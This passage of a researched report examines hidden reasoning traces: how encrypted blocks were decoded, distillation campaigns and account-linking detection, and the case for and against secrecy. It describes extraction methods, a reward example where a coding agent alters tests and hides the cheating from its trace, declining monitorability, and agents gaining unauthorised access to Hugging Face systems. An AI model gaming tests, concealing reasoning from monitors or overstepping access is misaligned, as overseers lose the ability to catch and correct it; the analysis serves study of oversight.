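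A second set of tests measured how likely each open model was to produce the next 16 tokens of Opus 4.8's text exactly. Kimi-K3 would have needed about 10 billion attempts to do this for the reasoning, so the researchers found no evidence that it had memorised the traces. This is only weak evidence against distillation, because the researchers had generated the traces themselves, and a developer who had trained on Claude's reasoning would have used other examples.

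The models differed more clearly on the visible answers. Given Opus 4.8's complete reasoning, Kimi-K3 would have needed about 100,000 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of the answer, GLM-5.2 about 10 million, and Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash more than 100 trillion each. All four had the same reasoning, so the difference can't be due only to the reasoning revealing the answer.

On programming problems, GLM-5.2 predicted the reasoning of four consecutive Anthropic models about as well as its own. But most of the open models predicted other models' reasoning better than their own, so this measure is a poor guide to whether one model was trained on another's output, and Panfilov and colleagues warn against treating it as confirmation.

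Finally, the researchers trained a classifier to tell models apart by their writing style on 90 mathematics and programming problems. A score of 1.0 means that it always succeeds, and 0.5 means that it is guessing. Starting a model's reasoning with four words from Opus 4.8's reasoning reduced the score against Opus 4.8 from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2 and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi-K3. Four words from GPT-5.6 Sol reduced Kimi-K3's score against that model from 0.97 to 0.93. Openings from a model's own earlier reasoning had no such effect, and neither DeepSeek-V3.1 nor Inkling became more similar in style to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The effects are real but small, and the classifier could still nearly always tell the models apart.

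#### Why this cannot establish distillation

Panfilov and colleagues state that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". It covered few problems, mostly from benchmarks, and they could not collect more traces because the providers had already fixed the flaw. Their decoded text may differ from the real reasoning. They also accessed the open models through several hosting companies, whose software could have affected the results.

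Even a perfect measurement of resemblance would not show how it arose. The strongest effects in these tests concern visible answers, and Claude's are widely available on the web. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in plain text, so a developer could have trained a model on Claude's style of reasoning without decrypting anything. The influence might also be indirect. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes how a developer may use a commercial model to produce some initial data, train a small specialised model on it, and use that model to generate much more. After several such steps, nobody can say exactly how much the commercial model contributed.

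The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?* goes beyond the findings, since none of the tests can detect how a developer obtained its training text. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the paper's authors, was more careful. He told The Stack, "There's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior," but added that the observations were consistent with distillation.

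## Extraction campaigns and detection by account

The style of a model's answers is weak evidence of how its developer obtained the training text. Providers have other evidence because they know which accounts sent which requests. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign in which thousands of accounts tried to extract its models' reasoning.

### The July campaign

According to Johnson, on 1 July 2026 OpenAI first saw a low level of activity in which the operators replayed encrypted reasoning from one conversation in another. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a "relevant extraction pattern". The number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

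| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Matthew Green reports that blocks work across sessions and accounts |
| 1 July | First activity that OpenAI observed |
| Early July | Panfilov and colleagues run their extraction tests |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 |
| 24–25 July | 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users |
| 28 July | OpenAI disrupts the campaign |
| August | Panfilov and colleagues publish their paper |
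| 30 September | OpenAI discloses the campaign |

The operators can't have learned the method from the August paper, which appeared after OpenAI had stopped them, but they could have learned it from Green's post or found it themselves. Some of the earliest activity may have been research, since Panfilov and colleagues were testing the same weakness at the time, but that can't explain 4,000 users in two days.

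Johnson doesn't report how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded. A model may refuse or copy only part of a trace, and recovering one trace may take several prompts, as it did for Panfilov and colleagues with GPT-5.6 Luna. If half the prompts succeeded, the operators got 8,000 traces in two days, nearly as many as the 10,000 examples on which Zhang and colleagues trained their student models. If one in ten succeeded, they got 1,600. The two days were only part of a four-week campaign.

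OpenAI calls the July activity the "earliest observed". Its ordinary API logs go back at most 30 days, so if investigators first searched them on 24 July, they could not have seen anything from before 24 June. The slow start in July suggests there was no large campaign before then, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

### The link to Moonshot AI

OpenAI said publicly that it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It attributed a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but its post cited no technical evidence, and it told Johnson that it was sharing nothing more "for security reasons". This is plausible, because the operators would learn which mistakes to avoid from any incriminating addresses or payment details that OpenAI published. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the attribution, and Moonshot AI is its direct competitor.

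Even if the attribution is right, "on behalf of" could mean employees, contractors or a company that sells training data. The attribution also doesn't establish that Moonshot trained a model on the results. OpenAI describes the activity only as "consistent with" adversarial distillation.

The campaign probably contributed little to Kimi K3. Moonshot released that model on 16 July, eight days before the busiest part of the campaign. Traces from the first two weeks of July could have entered the last stage of its training, but there were few of them. The July campaign and the stylistic tests on Kimi K3 are therefore separate evidence and do not confirm each other.

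OpenAI was more cautious while the campaign was under way. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, considered it too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Hours earlier, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Researchers responded to the government that there was no evidence for such claims, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's disclosure came two months later and would not have given them the evidence they wanted.

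Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but neither Johnson's article nor *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) includes a reply.

### Earlier attempts on Claude's reasoning

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had similarly accused Moonshot, along with DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of this seems to have been ordinary collection of answers on subjects such as programming and tool use.

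A smaller part concerned reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign. It doesn't say how many of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges belonged to this phase, or claim that the attempt succeeded. It also doesn't mention encrypted blocks, and Green's post came three months later.

DeepSeek's prompts instead gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. Zhang and colleagues later tested a similar reconstruction, but without having Claude do the reconstructing. Because Claude composes the reasoning anew after the response, the text may differ from the hidden trace, and protecting encrypted blocks does not prevent this method.

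Anthropic explained its attributions more fully than OpenAI did. It said that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had used similar metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic writes that it published the post to make the evidence available to everyone, but the post only describes the evidence, so outsiders can judge only whether the account is coherent.

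### The government warning

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They listed reasoning extraction among the advanced tactics.

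Some of the details are uncertain. The agencies write that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 appeared only about five weeks before Kimi K3, so the data could have contributed only to late training. They write that DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models, and those came out in August and September 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns.

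China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry had already answered the July accusations about Kimi K3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises that answer as a flat denial and an argument that companies in both countries distil models, in a note to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. The argument is correct about distillation in general, but it doesn't address the use of fraudulent accounts or the extraction of hidden reasoning.

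### How providers connect accounts

The 4,000 users in late July sent an average of four matching prompts each over two days. Nobody would notice four prompts from one account, and a usage limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign. The provider could see it only by looking at many accounts together.

A provider can find networks of accounts by linking any two that share something unusual, such as a payment card or an internet address. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an internet address with C, all three belong to one network, even though A and C have nothing in common. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had identical patterns of use and coordinated timing.

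The content of the requests is also evidence. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are probably an attempt to collect training data.

Both methods can flag honest users. If 300 students work on the same programming exercise in the same building, their accounts share an address, their requests arrive at the same time and their prompts look alike. A single mistaken link can also join an innocent group to a guilty one. The provider therefore needs several independent signs before it acts on a network of accounts, particularly if it intends to ban them all.

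Resellers make the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there buy it from proxy services, which the NSA, CISA and FBI call "transfer stations". One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The cards and addresses that connect these accounts belong to the reseller, so they can show that the accounts have one operator. Identifying the customer behind some of the requests takes further evidence, so outsiders would want to see how OpenAI linked its core cluster to Moonshot.

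The three agencies also advise providers to look for subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. These signs are suited to detecting the premium subscriptions that, according to the agencies, whole teams of developers share. Providers looking for them would have missed the July accounts if those accounts had little other activity.

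### Bans, sign-up controls and shared indicators

Johnson reports that after the July campaign, OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its controls on sign-up and infrastructure, and expanded its monitoring of networks. OpenAI prefers to remove a network all at once. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November post, OpenAI removes between several thousand and tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and the rate rose markedly in the summer.

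These totals are a poor measure of how well bans work. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. If an operator replaces every account the same day, 10,000 bans may mean that one network of 1,000 accounts was banned ten times.

Bans can still make extraction expensive. The last calculation of the cost of a trace, *c*/*p*, used the cost *c* of an attempt and its chance of success *p*. Now let a new account cost *a*, and let the provider ban it after *n* attempts. Each account then costs *a* + *nc* in total and yields *np* traces on average, so each trace costs

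(*a* + *nc*) / *np* = (*c* + *a*/*n*) / *p*.

Suppose an account costs $5, an attempt costs 10 cents, and the chance of success is 0.9%, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's figures from February come to about 670 exchanges per account. If a provider bans each account after 670 attempts, a trace costs about $12, hardly more than without bans, but if it bans each account after four, a trace costs $150. With the same early ban, a trace would cost only about $6 at GPT-6 Astra's 22.9% success rate. Fast bans and a low success rate reinforce each other, which fits OpenAI's stated aim, as 新智元 reports it, of leaving distillers with less material at a higher cost and a slower pace.

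Stricter sign-up raises *a*. Anthropic strengthened its verification of educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators of fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. Honest students and small companies must go through the same checks.

Sharing indicators, such as the addresses and usage patterns that identify a network, prevents an operator from simply moving to another company. The US agencies describe operations that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. OpenAI gave information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and said other companies' models had the same vulnerability. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes the Forum as the place where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate against unauthorised distillation. Sharing also spreads mistakes, so a customer whom one company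 wrongly bans may have trouble with the others.

The agencies advise providers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the collected text is less useful for training. For a wrongly suspected customer, this seems worse than a ban, because the customer would get poorer answers without knowing it and would have nothing to appeal against. The agencies also write that distillers use sophisticated tests to detect such countermeasures, so an honest customer is probably less likely than a distiller to notice them.

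### Blocks from other people's conversations

Investigators usually start from a suspicious question to a strong model, but someone who collects reasoning blocks from published logs may never question the strong model at all. The developer who published the log did that, perhaps months earlier, for an honest reason and from an ordinary account. The collector's first request sends the finished block to a weaker model.

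Panfilov and colleagues recovered 237,209 traces from OpenAI's models in this way, about fifteen times the number of prompts that OpenAI counted on the two busiest days of the July campaign. They didn't have to query the models that wrote those traces. A collector can't choose the questions, but traces from whatever developers were working on may be enough for someone who wants to train a coding agent.

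To notice this, a provider has to monitor the model that decodes the blocks and check where each block came from. Before the August fixes, checking a block's origin would have required a record of which account had received it. If the block contains an account identifier, the server can reject a request from any other account and treat the rejection as a warning.

A single rejection is weak evidence of extraction, because a user may be continuing a colleague's work, or a router may have sent the request to the wrong organisation, as happened to LiteLLM's customers. An account that submits blocks from 500 different owners is much harder to explain. The provider can count the owners per account without storing any text, and the count can expose such an account even if every block came from an honest conversation.

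### What monitoring has to keep

Anthropic's argument for retention is that a provider can't recognise widely spread misuse from single requests. The July campaign fits this argument, but a provider can sometimes connect requests without their text.

| What the provider wants to find | What it has to keep |
|---|---|
| Accounts with the same card or address | Billing and connection records |
| New accounts with very heavy use | The amount of use per account, which it needs for billing anyway |
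| Many accounts making similar extraction attempts | A classifier's result for each request, with the account and time |
| Blocks that belong to other accounts | A count of rejected blocks |
| Variations of one prompt across many accounts | The prompts, or fingerprints that show similarity |
| Extraction by a method nobody recognised at the time | The prompts and responses |

Zero data retention causes little difficulty for the first four rows, because their records contain no prompts or responses. If a classifier had recognised the July pattern, it could have marked all 16,000 prompts as they arrived, and OpenAI could still have seen the peak after deleting the text.

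The fifth row is harder because an ordinary hash changes completely when a prompt changes by one word, so it can't be used to detect that two prompts are variations of each other. A fingerprint that measures similarity can, but for the same reason it contains some information about the text. Whether a provider may keep one would depend on the contract.

Stored text matters most for the last row. A classifier can't mark a kind of attack its makers don't know about. Once investigators recognise a new method, they need the old requests to find out when it began and which accounts used it. Without those requests, OpenAI could have watched for the replay method from late July but might not have traced it back to 1 July.

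In practice, few distillers may benefit from zero data retention. OpenAI grants it only on approval, which a network of fraudulent accounts would struggle to get, and it keeps the usual 30-day logs for ordinary accounts. The greater risk is probably that somebody steals an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic writes that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

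The providers' new schemes, which scan conversations kept under the customer's control, are well suited to that case, because a customer whose credentials have been stolen has every reason to investigate. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards look for signs of stolen credentials, among other things, and send the alerts to the customer. OpenAI says that under Private Safety Processing it receives only the category and severity of a problem.

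A customer who is the distiller would receive the alerts about its own activity and could try to interfere with records on its own systems. Separate storage also makes it harder to compare customers. If 4,000 customers each made four suspicious requests, OpenAI would have to recognise the campaign from the categories and times of the alerts alone. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because OpenAI's staff can't check an alert against the content unless a customer who appeals chooses to share it.

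Anthropic says that until its new scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention, but only for their own internal business applications. This restriction limits the opportunity to resell access to strangers. Anthropic's classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all of this traffic, and the company can withdraw the arrangement from a customer who misuses it.

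## Costs and benefits of hiding reasoning

Providers use context binding, classifiers and account bans to stop customers from reading the reasoning they pay for. They do this for commercial and safety reasons. The safety reasons are partly convincing, but they justify less secrecy than the providers now practise.

### What the providers gain

Companies spend a great deal on learning how to train models that reason well, and competitors can learn some of this from the reasoning traces. Panfilov and colleagues note that traces can expose training techniques as well as ways of solving problems. LawAI, a legal research institute, disagrees with critics of distillation who often call it theft, because a distiller never obtains the model's weights or source code. It adds that copyright offers no help, because distillation can't copy the code that copyright might protect. But if the law protects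 a model's abilities so weakly, its owner has more reason to rely on secrecy. LawAI is also discussing distillation in general, which uses whatever the model returns, whereas someone who gets a server to decrypt a hidden trace takes text that the provider never meant to return in readable form.

The safety argument against distillation is that abilities are easier to copy than safeguards. Anthropic warns that developers who distil Claude illicitly can copy its abilities without building matching safeguards. Anthropic can ban a customer who uses Claude to attack computer systems, but it cannot control a copy on another company's machines. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for extraction that benefits a foreign adversary, whereas OpenAI's definition covers any systematic, unauthorised copying. OpenAI's definition fits this argument better because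 an American start-up that copied the same abilities without safeguards would create much the same danger. Hiding the reasoning traces only slows such copying, because a distiller can still learn from the answers.

Hiding the reasoning also lets a model consider harmful material without showing it to the user. If a bank asks how to protect elderly customers from telephone fraud, the model has to work out what a fraudster would do, but the bank doesn't need a script for committing the fraud.

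### Harmful content behind a safe answer

Panfilov and colleagues showed that this separation exists and depends on the trace staying secret. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a request about a common property crime, adapted from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The visible answer contained only advice on preventing the crime, but the trace, which they decoded with Claude Haiku 4.5, described how offenders commit it.

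The example is mild, because the methods were already well known. It is also a single proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether the model would reason as freely about something far more dangerous. Still, it fits earlier findings about open-weight models, whose reasoning traces anyone can read.

Panfilov and colleagues count the result in favour of hiding reasoning, because the customer received a safe answer even though the model's reasoning contained harmful material. But a provider that checks only the answer for harmful content is relying on encryption to keep harmful reasoning from the customer. When the encryption scheme let other models repeat the trace, the customer could get the harmful material left out of the answer.

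### Why providers leave the trace alone

A provider could instead train the model to keep harmful content out of its reasoning, but this could hide signs of misbehaviour that the provider reads the reasoning to find. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring the model's actions and outputs alone.

A simplified case shows what goes wrong. A developer trains a coding agent by giving it a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent can solve the task honestly 60% of the time, or it can always pass by altering the tests. To discourage cheating, the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the trace mentions a plan to cheat:

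reward = (1 if the tests pass) − (0.8 if the trace mentions cheating)

| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, the agent has no reason to hide its cheating, and a monitor can catch it by reading the trace. The penalty gives the agent the highest reward for cheating without revealing it in the trace. Increasing the penalty doesn't change this, because it applies only when the trace reveals the cheating.

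In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn, citing Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), that direct training of this kind may make a trace reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. They also see a limit to how much a model can conceal, because today's models need the trace as working memory for long chains of reasoning. An agent may therefore be unable to carry out a complicated deception without writing some of it down, though it can misbehave in simple ways without doing so.

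They also describe two weaker, indirect pressures. Training the answers to look good can affect the trace, since the same parts of the model produce both. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, their preference for pleasant reasoning can also affect training.

#### Whether publication would spoil the trace

The best argument for keeping traces from the public is that a company whose customers could read them would face complaints, lawsuits and bad press over ugly passages, and might start training its models not to write them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers not to train traces to "look nice" and declines to recommend publishing them, so that developers feel no outside pressure to "sanitize" them. The Forum represents companies that profit from secrecy, but Korbak and colleagues, who include government and academic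 researchers, see the same danger. They don't recommend for or against publishing traces.

Neither paper measures how strong the pressure would be. A company could also resist it by filtering harmful passages out of the displayed copy and never using the filter's results in training, much as it now has a second model write the summary. The argument therefore gives more direct support to a rule against training the trace than to hiding it.

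OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning traces of its leading models. Customers have to trust that it does this, and even a company that means to keep such a commitment can break it by accident. Panfilov and colleagues cite a May 2026 investigation by OpenAI researchers into the consequences of accidentally grading traces during training.

### Newer evidence on monitoring

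In March 2026, models seemed bad at disguising their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as writing it in lower case or avoiding certain words. The leading models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Telling them someone was monitoring their reasoning raised these rates slightly. Writing in lower case is very different from hiding a plan, so the test measures concealment only indirectly.

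By November, OpenAI had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better, and some with altered architectures, can do more reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over its trace. In the March study, one small mathematics model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the kind of training.

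Tests of finished models also suggest that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's tests before release, Astra's trace contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' traces did (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 LessWrong post). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before release, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The loss matters most when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in those cases.

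Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor even though OpenAI hid it from customers. Secrecy may remove one source of pressure on reasoning traces, but it evidently doesn't protect them from the effects of more capable models and new training methods. If traces keep becoming less useful for monitoring, this part of the providers' case for secrecy will weaken. The customers' case for access will also weaken, at least where they want it to catch misbehaviour.

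### What customers lose

#### Checking the bill

Customers can pay mostly for text they never see. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) reports that hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. In a less extreme example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), a model used 2,624 tokens for its reasoning and 326 for its answer, so 89% of the output charge was for hidden reasoning. If the provider had overstated the reasoning tokens by 20%, the charge would have risen by about 18%, and the customer would have had no direct way to detect it.

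*CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted outside auditor check both the number of hidden tokens and whether they contain meaningful reasoning. Its method detected inflated counts in experiments with a success rate of up to 94.7%, but this is not evidence that any provider overcharges.

The extraction experiments suggest that providers did not inflate their token counts for reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues used the reported counts to judge their recovered text, but the same comparison can also be used to check the counts. If providers had inflated them by 20%, complete copies would typically have been about 83% of the reported length, but the median was 100%. A provider could have escaped this check only by inflating its counts for readable text by the same proportion, which customers would be more likely to notice.

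#### Finding personal data

Customers also can't tell which personal data their own encrypted blocks contain. If a patient asks a hospital what information it holds about them, the hospital can search its AI agents' visible conversations but not the encrypted blocks stored beside them. Panfilov and colleagues add that people can't make informed decisions about sharing data if they can't find out how a model used it.

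#### Catching an agent's mistakes

O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to supervise agents. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and without it a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices. The provider can monitor the trace on the customer's behalf, but it knows less about the customer's business. For example, an agent's plan to empty a database table may look routine to the provider's monitor when the customer's engineer knows that the table has no backup and would be alarmed.

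### What summaries leave out

Customers who can't read the trace have to rely on the summary. In the pentagon problem described earlier, the summary suggested ordinary work, although Opus 4.8 had stated the answer, 60, before solving anything. It then worked out some lengths, broke off to recall the solution, and got as far as "38 + …". The least possible sum of distances is 38 + 19√3, and the problem asks for 38 + 19 + 3, so the model had apparently remembered part of the expression as well as the final number. It also placed the problem in a 2019 competition, although the problem is from 2025.

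The lengths in the summary appear in the trace, so the summary is selective rather than invented. But it omits whether the model derived the answer or remembered it. A customer would most want to know this, because a model that derived the answer is probably more likely to solve a new problem of the same kind.

Panfilov and colleagues do not report how often such summaries occur, so the fault could affect one summary in ten or one in a thousand. Their examples may also be unusual, because competition problems circulate widely and a model is more likely to have seen them before. The providers have both the summaries and the traces, so they could easily measure the rate.

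Summaries can also make reasoning look more orderly than it was. Barely legible traces seem to be more common in OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, than in Claude or Gemini. A fluent summary hides the fact that even the provider might struggle to follow such a trace.

Access to the full trace would fix the problems with the summary, but Korbak and colleagues point out that the trace is itself an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Customers who read all of it could still miss reasoning that the model never wrote down.

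### Proposals for partial disclosure

The main proposals differ in how much of the reasoning trace they reveal and to whom. A warning about personal data would reveal almost nothing, and a better summary would reveal more. Auditor access would reveal whole traces to auditors, and opening older models would reveal them to any customer.

#### Warnings about personal data

Panfilov and colleagues ask that providers at least disclose when personal data enters a hidden trace, and explain exactly how the encryption protects it. The server has the trace in plain text before encrypting it, so it could run a detector first and return a short notice, for example that the block contains an email address and a password. The server needn't keep a copy, so this would also work for customers with zero data retention. The notice would help people who store or publish logs, and anyone whose details are in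 them.

The notices would often be wrong. In the scan of public logs, 1,028 of 315,320 blocks contained a real private item. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 925 correct notices and 3,143 false ones, and miss about 103 blocks containing private items. Customers might learn to ignore the notices, or treat an unmarked block as safe to publish.

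A warning carries almost no risk of distillation, but it brings back some privacy risk. If the software logs the warning next to the block, a thief learns which blocks are worth trying to decode. The warning is also a new side channel, like reasoning length in Matthew Green's experiment, because whether it appears can depend on a secret in the model's instructions. Sending it only to the account's administrator would reduce both risks.

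#### More faithful summaries

Better summaries would help nearly every customer, particularly those who supervise agents. They would also bring back the risk of distillation, because a detailed, accurate summary makes the trace easier to reconstruct.

But a summary can be more faithful without being much more detailed. In the pentagon example, one more sentence would have corrected the false impression by saying that the model recognised the problem and stated an answer before working it out. That would help the customer and be almost no use to a competitor, because it contains no method. Providers could add similar notes when a model guesses, ignores an instruction or fails to check its result. They could also publish how often their summaries omit such things. If they compared 1,000 summaries with the traces and found serious omissions in 50, the true rate would probably be between about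 4% and 7%.

Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences which consider whole batches of requests could work better than those that judge each answer alone. This would suit summaries well. A provider could offer detailed summaries, which help programmers find bugs, and watch for customers who collect enough of them to train a model, such as 10,000. However, this would mean more monitoring of honest customers, and a distiller could spread its requests across many accounts.

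A summary cannot be complete if it has to leave out harmful content. The provider could mark these gaps so that customers at least know something is missing.

#### Access for selected auditors

A provider could let a few outsiders read full traces under a confidentiality agreement. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. These outsiders could help most with the first and last. A billing auditor like the one *CoIn* proposes could use the same access.

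Auditors can also act for people who aren't customers. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that gains in ability must not come at the expense of scrutiny. They describe how OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. The victim of such an attack has a strong interest in knowing what the agents were reasoning about, but better summaries for OpenAI's customers would not help it.

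The distillation risk is small as long as the auditors keep the traces secure. The privacy risk is larger if they read real customers' conversations, which a zero data retention agreement may rule out. Auditors can avoid reading those conversations by writing their own test questions, but they would then miss problems that occur only in real use. Auditing also brings back some of the pressure to sanitise traces, because a provider that expects a critical report has a reason to make them look better.

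Auditors are also likely to miss rare faults. If a serious fault appears in one trace in 10,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 traces has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If 100,000 customers each read one trace, about ten would see it. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues, setting commercial concerns aside, consider broad access better for safety than oversight by a small group of researchers. Most customers would not read their traces closely, but those whose agent had failed would.

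#### Opening older models

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Customers of those models could then read the full reasoning, search it for personal data and check their bills. Researchers could measure how often summaries of the reasoning are misleading.

Releasing a model's reasoning traces after a delay fully exposes that model to distillation again. A provider could therefore wait until an open-weight model has matched it, since distillers can then get similar traces for free. Age alone is a poor guide, because an old closed model may still be better than any open one. The provider would also have to filter harmful content from the displayed text. If developers know during training that customers will eventually read a model's traces, they may feel some of the pressure that Korbak and colleagues fear, though a delay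 of a year or two should weaken it.

The change should apply only to new requests. If a provider also decrypted old blocks for anyone who sent them in, it would expose passwords and personal details in logs that people published believing nobody could read the blocks. Studying old models can also answer only some of the important questions. Monitorability has recently declined in the newest models, and their reasoning would remain hidden until they too were out of date.
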